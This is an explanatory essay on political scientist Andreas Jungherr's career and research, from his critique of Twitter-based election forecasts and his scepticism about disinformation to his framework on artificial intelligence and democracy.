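# Andreas Jungherr: career and research on digital media, artificial intelligence and democracy

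## Education, doctorate and academic posts to 2021

Andreas Jungherr is a German political scientist at the University of Bamberg who studies how digital technology changes politics, from election campaigns on Twitter to, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). His work is relevant to the debate about AI and democracy because he measures how people react to AI in politics, and because he has spent much of his career doubting large claims about how digital media affect voters or what they reveal about them. His doubts date back to his doctorate on Twitter.

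### Studies and posts

Jungherr studied history and English at the University of Konstanz from 2002 and took his master's degree at the University of Mainz in 2009, with political science as his main subject and history and American studies as minor ones. These dates, and those of his later posts, come from the University of Bamberg's *Prof. Dr. Andreas Jungherr*, his curriculum vitae. Twitter (now X) was then three years old and allowed messages of up to 140 characters. According to bidt's *Portrait* of him, he began experimenting with Twitter data while writing his master's thesis, and was already working on digital election campaigns. (The bidt is the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation, and he now sits on its board of directors.)

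From 2009 to 2014 he was a research assistant at Bamberg's chair of political sociology, which studies how social groups and institutions shape political behaviour such as voting. While there, he wrote his doctorate and attended the Oxford Internet Institute's summer doctoral programme in 2010 and a workshop in Groningen in 2012 on analysing how networks of people change over time. After receiving his doctorate in 2014, he spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Mannheim, at a chair of political psychology, which studies individual attitudes and how people form them.

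Jungherr was junior professor of social science data collection and analysis at Konstanz from 2016 to 2020. A junior professorship is a fixed-term German post for early-career researchers, and he passed its interim evaluation in summer 2019. He was also a visiting professor in the University of Zurich's political science department in 2018–19 and a principal investigator in a large Konstanz research programme on the politics of inequality in 2019–20. He then spent a year at the University of Jena (2020–21) as professor of communication science with a focus on digitalisation and the public sphere. In 2021 he returned to Bamberg to take up the chair he still holds.

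This path is slightly unusual for someone who works on digital media, and it helps explain his criticism of other people's Twitter research. He studied voters and attitudes before he turned to Twitter data, and his objections are mostly ones a survey methodologist would raise.

### Digital trace data and the dissertation

Posts, mentions and links are examples of digital trace data, the records people leave when they use digital services. These records appeal to researchers because they are plentiful, arrive in real time and have not been influenced by an interviewer. But nobody designed them to measure anything, so researchers who use them to study public opinion have to show what the counts represent.

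Jungherr addressed that problem in his dissertation, *The Use of Twitter in the Analysis of Political Phenomena*, which he submitted in 2014. The book version appeared a year later as *Analyzing Political Communication with Digital Trace Data* (Jungherr, 2015). In it, he argues that researchers must start from the process that generates the data, that is, why people turn to a digital service at a political moment and what traces they leave there. Users' interests, attitudes and attention to politics affect how a political event shows up in the data, so a valid inference has to account for them.

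When two candidates debate on television, only some viewers use Twitter, and only a few of those care enough about politics to post. They post about whatever struck them, such as a gaffe or a joke. The researcher then collects only the messages that contain certain keywords. A count of these tweets may be a good guide to what politically interested Twitter users noticed that evening but a poor guide to how the country will vote. The book applies the framework to messages about the 2009 German federal election, with separate chapters on Twitter as a sensor of attention to politics, its connection with the media, and its use as a predictor of electoral success. In 2015 the information technology and politics section of the American Political Science Association gave the work its best dissertation award.

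### The dispute over predicting the 2009 election

By then Jungherr had already argued in print about whether Twitter could predict elections. *Predicting Elections with Twitter* (2010), by Tumasjan, Sprenger and two other management researchers at the Technical University of Munich, examined whether Twitter had mirrored the result of Germany's parliamentary election of 27 September 2009. The study covered 104,003 tweets from 13 August to 19 September that named one of six parties or one of their prominent politicians. It was the first published attempt to estimate a national election result from Twitter, according to *140 Characters to Victory?* (2015), a paper on forecasting a British election.

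Their forecasting rule could hardly be simpler. Count the tweets that mention each party, convert the counts into shares of all party mentions, and read the shares as vote shares. To score the forecast they used the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average gap between forecast and result, ignoring whether the forecast was too high or too low. If m is a party's share of mentions, v its share of the vote and n the number of parties, then

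MAE = (|m₁ − v₁| + |m₂ − v₂| + … + |mₙ − vₙ|) / n.

The Twitter-based forecast had an error of 1.65 percentage points. In *Election Forecasts with Twitter*, a longer version of the study, Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2011) reported that the final polls of six research institutes had errors of between 1.1 and 1.7 points. On these figures, the forecast's accuracy was close to that of the polls.

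The Munich group knew that Twitter users were not representative of the electorate. About 4% of the users in their data had written more than 40% of the messages. They suggested that Twitter works somewhat like a market, in that users weigh information when they decide whom to follow and which messages to pass on, so individual biases can cancel out. They presented this as a theory to investigate and admitted that they did not yet understand the mechanism.

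Jungherr replied to the Munich group with Pascal Jürgens, a communication researcher at Mainz, and Harald Schoen, a political scientist at Bamberg. A German version, *Twitterprognosen*, appeared on a Zeit Online politics blog in December 2010, with a subtitle about why the Pirate Party had "almost" won the election. The journal article, *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009* (2012), began by repeating the original calculation with the three researchers' own collection of campaign tweets. They found 178,825 party mentions for the same weeks, compared with the Munich group's 102,666. They could not explain the difference, because the original paper did not specify how the group had gathered its tweets. The parties' shares were still similar, and with the same six parties the fit was slightly better than in the original, with an error of 1.51 points.

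Then they added a seventh party. The Pirate Party campaigned on internet policy and had a large and noisy following online.

| Party | Vote, six parties (%) | Mentions, original count (%) | Mentions, replication (%) | Vote, seven parties (%) | Mentions with Pirates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU (Christian Democrats) | 29.0 | 30.1 | 28.6 | 28.4 | 18.6 |
| CSU (Bavarian sister party) | 6.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
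| SPD (Social Democrats) | 24.5 | 26.6 | 22.6 | 24.0 | 14.7 |
| FDP (Liberals) | 15.5 | 17.3 | 17.2 | 15.2 | 11.2 |
| Die Linke (The Left) | 12.7 | 12.4 | 12.7 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| Grüne (Greens) | 11.4 | 8.0 | 14.2 | 11.1 | 9.3 |
| Piraten (Pirate Party) | – | – | – | 2.1 | 34.8 |
| Mean absolute error | | 1.65 | 1.51 | | over 9 |

Under this method, the Pirates should have become the strongest party in parliament and probably supplied the chancellor, but they won about 2% of the vote. Half of the new error comes from overestimating the Pirates' share. The other half arises because shares must add up to 100%, so when one party takes a third of all mentions, every other party's share falls below its real result.

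The Munich group could reply that everyone knew the Pirates had no chance. Jungherr and his co-authors anticipated this reply and argued that if that knowledge came from opinion polls, the method needs polls to decide which parties to count and is no longer an independent forecasting tool. I think this circularity is avoidable, though.

The 2010 paper did state a criterion, though only in passing. It counted the parties represented in parliament, a rule anyone can apply before an election without looking at a poll. But the method then provides no information about new parties, for which a new source would be most useful. Leaving them out is also hard to reconcile with the paper's broader conclusion that Twitter is a valid indicator of political sentiment in general.

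The choice of dates also mattered, though less. The original collection began on a Thursday with no special place in the campaign and stopped on a Saturday eight days before the vote, and the paper gave no reason for either date. Jungherr and colleagues left the Pirates out again and changed the dates. Extending the count to election day raised the error from 1.51 to 2.13 points. Keeping the original end date but starting later, so that only more recent tweets counted, also raised the error steadily. It was 1.62 points for a start on 20 August, 1.82 for 27 August, 1.90 for 3 September, 2.17 for 10 September, and 3.34 when only the last three days were counted.

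These errors are less damning than the Pirate result. In *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data*, Gayo-Avello (2012) proposed a crude baseline for such forecasts, which assumes that every party repeats its result from the previous election. For Germany in 2009, that baseline gives an error of 3.75 points, and every window beats it. The moving dates do undermine the comparison with polls, since 2.13 points is outside the range of the six institutes and nobody could have known in advance that 19 September was a good day to stop.

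In *Where There is a Sea There are Pirates*, the Munich group (Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues, 2012) maintained that both the data and the analyses supported their original conclusions. By Gayo-Avello's account, they also argued that Twitter data should complement polls rather than replace them, and that the prediction method had not been their main contribution. He found the counterarguments unconvincing and took these statements as a retreat. He is a little unfair on the first statement, because the 2010 paper had already suggested that Twitter "may complement traditional methods of political forecasting". He is also not neutral, since he had criticised Twitter forecasts himself and later wrote a book with Jungherr. His review is still useful as a survey of the wider field. Half of 14 attempts to predict elections from tweets had succeeded, and researchers had written up all 14 after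 the elections.

### Attention rather than support

Because one awkward party in one election is a narrow basis for rejecting a method, Jungherr, Schoen and colleagues (2017) ran a larger test on the federal election of 22 September 2013 in *Digital Trace Data in the Study of Public Opinion*. They bought the data from a commercial vendor and kept 1,390,571 messages by 98,149 users who had set Twitter to German. They counted mentions of eight parties, including the Pirates and the new Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), from 1 July to election day.

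The polls missed the result by 1.07 points on average, and assuming that parties would repeat their 2009 results gave an error of 3.58. Every forecast based on tweets was less accurate than either. Shares of keyword mentions were off by 7.36 points and shares of hashtags by 9.68. Counting only favourable tweets, as other researchers had recommended, increased the error to 13.08 points when the team coded a sample by hand, 14.79 with automated text analysis, and 16.77 with hashtags in which users had marked a party with a plus sign.

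The newcomers accounted for only part of the error this time. If the published keyword counts are limited to the six parties of the outgoing parliament, as the Munich group's rule would require, the average error is about 7.7 points. Much of it is due to the Liberals, who drew almost 17% of all party mentions but won 4.8% of the vote. Jungherr and colleagues thought the high share of mentions probably reflected the media attention that followed the party's poor result in a Bavarian state election shortly before.

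This restates the dissertation's argument in terms of measurement theory. Earlier studies had checked whether tweets rise and fall with votes or polls (convergent validity), but not whether they might correspond more closely to something else (discriminant validity), most obviously attention. Attention can accompany support, for instance when a clear favourite dominates a race, but scandals attract it as well. It is also far more volatile than support for a party. In the summer of 2013, 434 tweets mentioned the Liberals by keyword on the median day, compared with 18,465 on the busiest day. Posting a tweet also differs from answering a survey question because each user is reacting to something different, such as a news report or another user's message.

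After 2013, it seems hard to dispute that mention counts are an unreliable measure of support. It is less certain that they measure *public* attention, since Twitter users differ from the population in what they notice as well as in how they vote. The paper includes a warning against assuming that attention on Twitter reflects public attention.

Jungherr later turned to methods that give the researcher more control. The University of Bamberg's English profile of him lists the experimental measurement of communication effects among his interests. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give respondents different information so that they can attribute differences in the answers to that information. Unlike with a collection of tweets, everyone answers the same question and the researcher knows what each person saw beforehand. Many such studies are also preregistered, meaning that the researchers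 publicly record their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect the data. The Munich group's list of parties and closing date would have been much less open to dispute if the group had put them on record in August 2009.

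## Books on digital campaigning, the public arena and disinformation

*Retooling Politics* (2020), by Jungherr, Rivero and Gayo-Avello, opens with Donald Trump's entry into the race for the Republican nomination in June 2015. Journalists had to decide whether to take him seriously, and they looked to social media for an answer. Retweets and likes are a poor guide to public opinion, with the same faults that Jungherr had found in Twitter forecasts, but they helped Trump because reporters read them as a sign that he was in touch with Americans. A poor measure of opinion can still affect a campaign if enough people act on it. The book is about changes of this sort in how people do politics.

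### Old needs and new tools

Gonzalo Rivero, a political scientist, was then at Westat, a research company in Maryland. Daniel Gayo-Avello, the critic of Twitter forecasts, is a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo in Spain. In the book's ninth chapter, *Digital Media in Politics* (2020), the three authors say they started by asking what digital media are doing to politics and how anyone can know.

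They begin with what political actors need rather than what the technology can do. They also distinguish a country's basic institutions (polity) and the content of its rules (policy) from the competition over both (politics), where they expect digital media to matter most. Anyone in that competition has six needs, most of which are much older than the internet.

| Need | What digital media change | What limits the change |
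|---|---|---|
| Getting into the flow of political information | Many more outlets cover politics, and a few editors no longer decide what is news | Most items vanish unless media coverage or prolonged talk amplifies them |
| Reaching people | Campaigns can use new channels and allies, and platform companies become intermediaries | Campaigns must adapt to unfamiliar rhythms and conventions |
| Changing minds | People receive political messages from friends online | Social ties and existing motives can weaken or cancel direct effects |
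| Coordinating supporters | People who already want to act can organise quickly and cheaply | Getting people to cooperate in the first place is still hard |
| Building organisations | Movements such as Occupy can form without a central organisation | They rarely last, and informal hierarchies cause trouble |
| Collecting and interpreting data | Campaigns, officials and journalists have far more data about behaviour | Easily measured things can crowd out important ones |

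Vote Leave, which campaigned for Britain's exit from the European Union in 2016, had an acute need for sympathisers' contact details, which parties and trade unions spend years collecting, because it was only months old. It showed Facebook advertisements to people who had liked well-known eurosceptic pages, used Facebook's software to find similar users, and tried to get both groups to register. Four weeks before the referendum, it also offered £50 million to anyone who predicted the winner of all 51 matches in that summer's European football championship. About 120,000 people entered and gave their contact details, but nobody won. In the last 24 hours, the campaign sent half a million text messages reminding people to vote.

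Leave won by about 1.3 million votes. Jungherr and colleagues say that any small edge could have been decisive at such a margin, but they also call the role of digital media in the result "far from decisive". Their figures for the text messages fit the second judgement better. Even if every message had reached a different person and changed that person's vote from Remain to Leave, Leave would still have won without them by about 300,000 votes. Jungherr and colleagues give no comparable figures for the Facebook advertisements.

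They see gradual changes inside existing institutions, so they reject the claim that digital media have transformed politics. New practices and voices appear, but established power structures mostly survive. They also reject the claim that nothing has changed, since it overlooks weak or indirect effects, such as traditional news organisations' loss of authority. In bidt's portrait, Jungherr traces similar errors to two research habits. Scholars who study only the tools that campaigns use tend to overestimate the tools' effects, while those who measure only effects tend to miss changes in political practice.

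This middle position is sensible but hard to test without some threshold for how much power must change hands before politics counts as transformed. Much of the evidence also comes from the United States, where campaigns are unusually expensive and party conflict is unusually bitter. The authors admit that it would be naive to generalise uncritically from there, and they leave readers to judge which findings apply elsewhere. *Digital Turbulence*, published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to Germany's Green party, draws on the book's account of politics but makes the stronger claim that the key consequences of digital change are the disruption of established power structures and possibly more political turbulence.

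Jungherr has since moved some way towards that view. Jungherr (2025) still rejects both extremes in *Wahlkampf digital* ("Digital campaigning"), an essay that Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education published weeks before a national election. But he now argues that digital media help challengers more than established parties, and that this can upset political balances. He attributes the difference to incentives rather than to the technology. A new party with little money has to try cheap tools and can build its organisation around them. In an established party, advisers who call for more digital campaigning may reduce their own influence.

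He writes, for example, that neither the climate movement Fridays for Future nor the AfD could have started operating so quickly or attracted comparable attention without freely available digital tools. This is plausible, but he does not compare them with challengers that had the same tools and failed, such as the Pirate Party of 2009. He does acknowledge that movements such as Fridays for Future and Occupy Wall Street have struggled to turn attention into legislation.

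The essay also explains why campaigning has become harder. In 2024, 67% of German respondents to a Reuters Institute survey got news through digital media and 34% through social media, compared with 20% for print. People with little interest in politics used to see television news whether they meant to or not. Now they can avoid it, so parties have to make things people will click on and share, or appear where large audiences already are. In 2024, Kamala Harris's campaign tried the first approach with short videos, and Trump's tried the second with popular podcasts. Jungherr warns against concluding from these examples that either approach worked.

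He is equally cautious about microtargeting, which means showing political advertisements only to people with selected characteristics. It could help candidates with small budgets or let parties make controversial promises out of public view, but he finds no empirical evidence that the feared dangers have materialised. He thinks the claim that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica influenced the 2016 votes in Britain and America has been disproved. He concludes that if opponents of democracy gain from digitalisation, the cause will be the inertia of established parties and institutions. That puts a lot of responsibility on the parties, given that he also describes German public debate as dependent on American and Chinese companies that European governments can influence only indirectly.

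### The public arena

Jungherr had already written about this dependence on platforms in an earlier book with Ralph Schroeder, a sociologist at the Oxford Internet Institute. *Digital Transformations of the Public Arena* (Jungherr and Schroeder, 2021), which appeared in print in January 2022, offers a framework for understanding how digital technology has changed public debate. The framework's central concept comes from Schroeder's *Social Theory after the Internet*, which Jungherr reviewed in 2019.

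The public arena consists of the media and platforms through which political information becomes visible to a society. The term replaces the "public sphere" of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who described a space in which citizens discuss common affairs and, ideally, settle them by argument. Schroeder and Jungherr prefer "arena" because it includes conflict as well as consensus. In Schroeder's account, attention in the arena is also limited, so an actor or issue that gains visibility takes it from another. Researchers can therefore use the concept to study who gets seen and who controls access, even where debate is not free. The book's three cases are the United States, Germany and China.

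Before digital media, newspapers, broadcasters and parties largely decided who could enter the public arena. Now almost anyone can publish, but a message still needs amplification to reach an audience. Platforms provide it in several ways at once: users share a post, algorithms rank it, and its author may pay to have it displayed. Outsiders can rarely tell which of these put a message in front of them. Politicians and journalists can also see how platform users react, and may mistake those reactions for the views of the public.

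Established media have lost their near-monopoly on access, along with much of the advertising that paid for journalism. They can still bring a story from a small online circle to a mass audience. They also produce most of the regular reporting on politics, which platforms distribute efficiently but do little to replace, especially at the local level. Schroeder and Jungherr want platforms to be more open about why users see particular content, and news organisations to defend their impartiality. They suggest that societies, in turn, should tolerate a noisier and ruder arena, which may be a minor drawback compared with the benefit of keeping powerful institutions in check.

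The noise includes hostility and misogyny, and how much harm it does depends on whom it affects. Abuse that drives people out of politics silences them as surely as editors once did by ignoring them. Weighing the voices gained against those lost would require evidence on who withdraws, which a framework for visibility does not provide by itself.

### Why he doubts the danger of disinformation

The two authors regarded the alarm about disinformation (false or misleading content that people spread deliberately) as a moral panic that distracted from these structural changes. Jungherr had already contributed a chapter on the reach and effects of disinformation to *Was ist Desinformation* (2020), a volume from the German state media regulator Landesanstalt für Medien NRW.

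Jungherr told bidt that disinformation is dangerous when it convinces large numbers of people of things that are untrue and run against their own interests as they understand them. He thinks this is very difficult to do. If it were easy, he adds, campaigners would have less trouble winning broad support for action on climate change.

Jungherr (2024), in *Foundational questions for the regulation of digital disinformation*, cites American research on the reach of disinformation, which found that unreliable sources made up a very small share of what people consumed. He acknowledges that this evidence is thin. Counting visits to known sources may miss messenger services and accounts that keep changing, and asking people whether they believe a false statement may measure party loyalty instead of belief. There is even less evidence for countries other than the United States.

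A false message that reaches someone still competes with everything else that person hears. Those most likely to share such content tend to already agree with its political message, and Jungherr thinks they often share it to show which side they are on. He makes an exception for people at risk of radicalisation and for groups with closed communication environments, where false claims could build up unchallenged.

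Jungherr also argues that false claims reach large audiences mainly when politicians make them and news media repeat them, yet public debate concentrates on foreign actors and ordinary users. He complained to bidt of "very poor elite discipline". He therefore distrusts laws that would have governments and platforms police the truth of what citizens post. Such laws raise the question of who decides what is true, and a hostile actor could still divide a society with accurate information.

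His point about elites limits what the figures on reach can prove, because a count of visits to unreliable websites does not include a president's false statement on the evening news. In *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024) argue that elites and mass media drove the campaign that led a sizeable part of the American public to profess to believe that Trump had won the 2020 election. This is a good defence of digital media, but it gives less support to the view that disinformation in general does little harm. Jungherr's case is strongest as a claim about digital disinformation only.

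### The experiment on warnings

Warnings about disinformation may also do harm if the threat is smaller than people think. Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch, a communication researcher at National Taiwan University, tested this in a preregistered survey experiment. On 9 May 2022 they recruited 1,800 Americans through the survey company Prolific, and 1,790 passed an attention check. Of these, 596 read an alarmist article about disinformation, and 590 read a balanced one that cited the same studies in almost the same words but added findings on limited reach and effects. A control group of 604 read nothing.

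The table gives the difference between each group and the control group on scales from 1 to 7, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Alarmist article | Balanced article |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived threat of disinformation | +0.17 (0.03 to 0.32) | −0.81 (−0.98 to −0.63) |
| Satisfaction with US democracy | −0.19 (−0.37 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.19) |
| Support for restricting online speech | +0.19 (0.01 to 0.38) | +0.02 (−0.16 to 0.20) |
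| Acceptance of election results | −0.10 (−0.32 to 0.12) | +0.08 (−0.14 to 0.30) |
| Support for pluralistic debate | −0.10 (−0.29 to 0.09) | +0.01 (−0.18 to 0.20) |
| Support for democracy as a system | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.09) | +0.04 (−0.08 to 0.15) |
| Exempting politicians and news media from fact-checking | −0.16 (−0.32 to 0.00) | −0.05 (−0.22 to 0.12) |

The clearest result by far is that the balanced article calmed people. The control group already rated the threat at 5.6 out of 7, which left the alarmist article little room to raise it. The harm from alarmism is much less certain. The effects on satisfaction and on support for restrictions are under a fifth of a point, and both intervals almost include zero. With seven outcomes, a strict correction for multiple tests would leave neither effect significant, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had predicted both in advance. They call for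 further tests of the result on satisfaction.

The balanced article lowered the perceived threat by nearly five times as much as the alarmist one raised it, but demand for restrictions did not change. If fear drives that demand, it should have fallen. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people are quicker to ask for protection than to give it up, but they did not test this. They also expect small effects to build up as people repeatedly encounter warnings, which exposure to a single article cannot show. Whether more support for regulation is harmful depends on how serious a problem disinformation is, which is itself disputed.

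*The (un)intended consequences of emphasizing the threats of mis- and disinformation* also describes how constant attention to falsehood may reduce trust in accurate news. In the interview with bidt, Jungherr cited studies in which people warned about disinformation became better at spotting it but also more likely to reject true information.

### The case for a greater danger

In *Disinformation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, communication researchers von Sikorski and Hameleers judge the threat to be more serious. They argue that AI lowers the barriers for malicious actors and allows targeted deception on an unprecedented scale, amplified by fake accounts and invented personas. Their starkest example is Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which thousands of fake social media accounts spread coordinated false content. The country's constitutional court annulled the first round.

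Romania is a difficult case for Jungherr's argument because a campaign can disrupt an election without persuading large numbers of voters. In a crowded first round, a few percentage points can decide who advances. He and Rauchfleisch had limited their argument to Western democracies and excluded countries with weak institutions, at war or under heavy foreign influence, but Romania, as a member of the European Union, does not obviously fall under those exclusions. On the other hand, evidence that fake accounts existed does not show how many votes they changed. Some of the disruption also came from the court's decision to annul the election in response to the campaign.

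Jungherr and his opponents disagree largely because they rely on different evidence. He looks at exposure and average effects across a population, while they look at new technical capabilities and individual cases. The evidence on average effects favours sceptics such as Jungherr. Martini and Brodersen, in a German overview of the dispute, report that a review of more than 1,500 publications found no robust evidence that disinformation erodes democracy, particularly in the global North. But an average can hide a strong effect on a small group, and slow damage to trust is hard to measure. The main American studies of reach that Jungherr cites also date from 2019 and 2020, before generative AI was widely used, though in his 2025 essay he still considered the deceptive effect of AI fakes limited.

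The two sides also count different things as harm. Jungherr's later overview, *Political Disinformation*, distinguishes individual, collective and discursive harms, which is broader than the mass persuasion he described to bidt. Under this broader definition, Romania could count as a serious case even if few voters changed their minds. Researchers can't estimate how many did from a tally of fake accounts, because they would need to know who saw the coordinated posts and how those people would otherwise have voted.

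## The Bamberg chair and the turn to artificial intelligence

In 2021, Jungherr took up a chair that his University of Bamberg CV calls a professorship for the governance of innovative and complex technical systems. Its name did not yet refer to digital politics. Lasse Gerrits, who held the chair before him, marked his own appointment with a lecture on governing technological innovation, *For the love of complexity* (Gerrits, 2016).

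Jungherr's chair at the University of Bamberg is now called the Chair of Political Science, especially Digital Transformation. The name changed around the end of May 2023. The university's research database entry for the old chair, *Governance of Complex and Innovative Technological Systems*, gives 31 May as its closing date and lists the new chair as its successor. Jungherr's slides for a talk on 26 April, *Wirkpotenzial und Reichweite von digitaler Desinformation* (2023), still have the old name. The database entry does not explain the change, but the new name fits the chair's work better. Its main topics, according to the university's *Political Science, especially Digital Transformation*, are AI, computational social science, political communication and the digital public arena.

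### Projects on AI in politics

In May 2025 Jungherr joined the eight-member board of directors of the bidt, where he was already working on two AI projects. According to the bidt, the first examines how German parties use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video on request) and how this affects campaigns and public trust. He told the bidt that he most wants to know how parties learn about a new technology and pass on what they learn. This continues his argument that the inertia of established parties matters more than the tools.

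Florian Töpfl of the University of Passau leads the second project, on how Russian developers adapt large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to state propaganda. A model might learn the regime's narratives from its training text, or it might produce a correct answer that a separate filter then changes or blocks. A filter affects only its own product, but propaganda in training text could also end up in models that democracies use. The project therefore also covers what happens when authoritarian data enters democratic systems.

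At Bamberg, Jungherr leads a project within the European Union's Horizon research programme. The project examines how people react when AI helps to run citizen deliberation, which consists of organised discussions of a political question. An early study found that people were less willing to take part in discussions that AI helped to run.

### What AI needs in order to work

Much of this work builds on the article *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, published in July 2023, less than eight months after the release of ChatGPT. Jungherr (2023) wanted to replace what he saw as unfocused fears and enthusiasms with a list of specific areas where AI affects democracy. The Volkswagen Foundation funded the research as part of a larger project on political communication, according to the University of Bamberg's *New peer-reviewed article*.

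Jungherr began by distinguishing narrow AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Narrow AI learns from data in one domain to perform tasks in that domain. AGI would perceive, reason, decide and act on its own in varying contexts, at or above human level. He considered AGI "largely fictional" and based the framework on narrow AI, which he thought could succeed only under certain conditions.

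AI needs a digital representation of whatever it deals with, drawn from sensors or existing data. In *Künstliche Intelligenz und Demokratie*, a shorter German version for a general audience, Jungherr (2023) explains that such data are often scarce in politics because important events such as elections are rare and data protection keeps many political attitudes and decisions from being recorded. The connection between inputs and outcomes must also stay stable, unlike, for example, the link between Twitter mentions and votes.

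Jungherr's last condition is that the past should be a good guide to the future, morally as well as statistically. Police who use old crime statistics to predict crime may be relying on figures that partly reflect discrimination. More data would not solve this, because even a system that reproduced past patterns perfectly would perpetuate what many policies are meant to change.

Jungherr concludes that few political problems meet these conditions, which limits AI's effect on democracy. The argument works well for prediction but less well for generative AI, which he also includes. For example, a campaign can use generative AI to produce a leaflet in six languages even if past votes don't reliably predict future ones.

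### Self-rule and the public arena

Self-rule, which concerns individuals, is by far the largest of the framework's four areas of impact. To govern themselves, people must be able to find political information and express their views. Jungherr thinks the best-known fear about this, that algorithms show people only what they already agree with, is probably exaggerated. People may even see more opposing views online than elsewhere, although this can make political conflict more prominent.

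Jungherr is more worried about the economics of news. When a search engine answers a question itself, fewer readers visit the sites that supplied the information. Small and medium-sized outlets without a loyal audience lose income, and some may cut their political coverage or close. Political outsiders depend on such outlets more than established parties do, so they lose visibility. Well-known news brands might gain, especially if a flood of unreliable AI content makes people value sources they trust. But he expects their audience to be mainly people who already follow politics and, in countries without strong public broadcasters, can pay. Each step is plausible, but in 2023 he had little evidence of how large the effects would be.

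Several of these points come from *Artificial Intelligence and the Public Arena*, an article that he and Ralph Schroeder published earlier in 2023. It extends their idea of the public arena to systems that select and summarise content automatically. Its most useful contribution is the argument that AI learns what is typical in a set of cases, so it preserves common positions and tends to lose unusual ones. A system that summarised thousands of comments on a planned road, for example, might report the usual complaints about noise but leave out the few residents who would lose their only access. The authorities would then know less about the public than before, and minority views would have less chance of changing anything.

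Jungherr limits the claim to systems that nobody has adjusted. A designer could tell the system to look for rare objections, so the effect depends on choices that outsiders can rarely see. He and Schroeder therefore want platforms to make it possible to assess how they use AI, and Jungherr also calls for regular external audits. He applies the same demand to automated moderation, which platforms need because of the volume of posts. Software that removes every insulting message may also remove legitimate but rude protests.

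AI could also improve public debate by organising information for large groups or by inviting people with different opinions to the same discussion. Jungherr repeated a thought experiment about manipulation by Sanders and Schneier, in which lobbyists use AI to predict which bills are likely to pass. He considered such uses to lie largely in the future. He was more ready to see a danger in expert rule. If governments believe that AI can forecast how people will respond to a policy, the question may no longer be whether citizens are able to decide, but whether they should. Even poor forecasts could have this effect if they sounded authoritative.

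### Equality, elections and autocracies

AI can make some groups too visible and others not visible enough. A minority missing from the training data may also be missing from AI-based estimates of what the public wants. A group overrepresented in crime records may face more policing and harsher sentences. In American states that take the vote away from people convicted of serious crimes, this could gradually change who can vote. Elections could then no longer fully correct the bias, because it would have changed the electorate.

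AI can also weaken workers' political influence, because they lose income and bargaining power if firms use it mainly to replace labour. Jungherr's example is the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, in which screenwriters demanded protection against studios' use of AI.

For elections, Jungherr borrows the political scientist Adam Przeworski's description of democracy as "organized uncertainty", in which losers accept defeat because they expect a real chance next time. AI would threaten this if someone could use it to predict or steer results reliably, but Jungherr thinks voting is hard to predict because it happens rarely, the context changes each time, and modellers mostly cannot observe how an individual voted. In the German version, he recalls how Armin Laschet, the Christian Democrats' candidate for chancellor in 2021, damaged his campaign by laughing at the wrong moment. A system trained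 on earlier campaigns would not have predicted this. Campaigns can predict turnout and donations more easily, but he expects any advantage to be brief because opponents can get the same tools.

Jungherr is more concerned that people will believe AI can decide elections. In the ZVKI interview *Welche Fragen bleiben, wenn der Hype abebbt?*, he called it extremely dangerous when losers can blame their defeat on a manipulated information environment. This concern is plausible, but the closest test in his own work gives it little support. In his 2022 experiment with Adrian Rauchfleisch, an alarming article about disinformation had no clear effect on whether Americans accepted election results. But the experiment used only one article about disinformation, which is a weak substitute for years of stories about AI.

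The fourth area is competition between political systems. Democracies have an advantage over autocracies because their governments learn what is going wrong through free speech, a free press and elections. Autocrats suppress these signals and end up poorly informed. AI might let them recover some of this information through surveillance, as China has tried to do with large-scale data collection and its Social Credit System. Better planning and public services could then make autocracy more attractive. Firms in autocracies may also face fewer limits on collecting data to build AI.

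Jungherr presents this as a possibility that depends on autocracies having such an advantage. His own conditions give a reason to doubt that they do, since people who know the state is watching adjust their behavior, and surveillance may therefore produce plenty of data about obedience but much less about what citizens think. The German version omits this area and notes that American companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were dominating the development of language models.

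### Was general AI still fiction?

Jungherr wrote in 2023 that the idea of AGI came mostly from speculative fiction and had little to do with deployed systems or laboratory research. He argued that expecting AGI because narrow AI had succeeded was a category error. Even then, the line between the two was less clear than he suggested. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which he cites on text generation, showed that a single model could attempt new tasks after seeing a few examples, without separate training for each one. OpenAI had also already made AGI its stated goal.

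By late 2026 his description of existing AI is out of date. The same leading models can write software, prove new mathematical theorems and analyse images, and they work as agents that carry out long tasks without a person approving every step. They are not narrow in Jungherr's sense, but their abilities are still uneven, so whether they count as AGI depends on how strictly one applies the phrase "human or superhuman capabilities". They also developed from language models, and he had warned readers not to extrapolate from the promise of those models.

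In the article, Jungherr defends speculation and thought experiments, arguing that researchers who rely on data about the past and present would miss how democracy is changing. By that reasoning, he should have given more room to what AGI would do to the four areas, but he treats it as a distraction.

The four arguments depend on the premise to different degrees:

- **Self-rule:** The points about news income, moderation and the power of technology companies hold for narrow and general AI alike. The point about expert rule becomes more serious with general AI. Jungherr doubted how good the forecasts were, and if AI advice is in fact better than human advice, citizens have a stronger reason to defer to it.
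- **Equality:** Biased records remain a problem however capable the system is. The argument about work does depend on the premise, because Jungherr's hopeful case is that ageing societies could move scarce workers to tasks AI cannot do. General AI leaves fewer such tasks.
- **Elections:** No amount of intelligence reveals a secret ballot or makes elections more frequent, so his doubts about predicting votes mostly survive. They do not cover agents that talk to voters or run parts of a campaign. His expectation that advantages will be brief depends on all sides having access to similar systems.
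- **Competition with autocracies:** The claimed advantage in data matters most when AI needs large amounts of data about a particular population. It matters less for building general models, which also require computing power and skilled researchers. The stakes are higher, though, since a lead in general AI would affect the economy and the military at once.

The premise led him to underestimate AI more than to choose the wrong subjects. The advice to examine specific uses has aged better than the claim about AGI.

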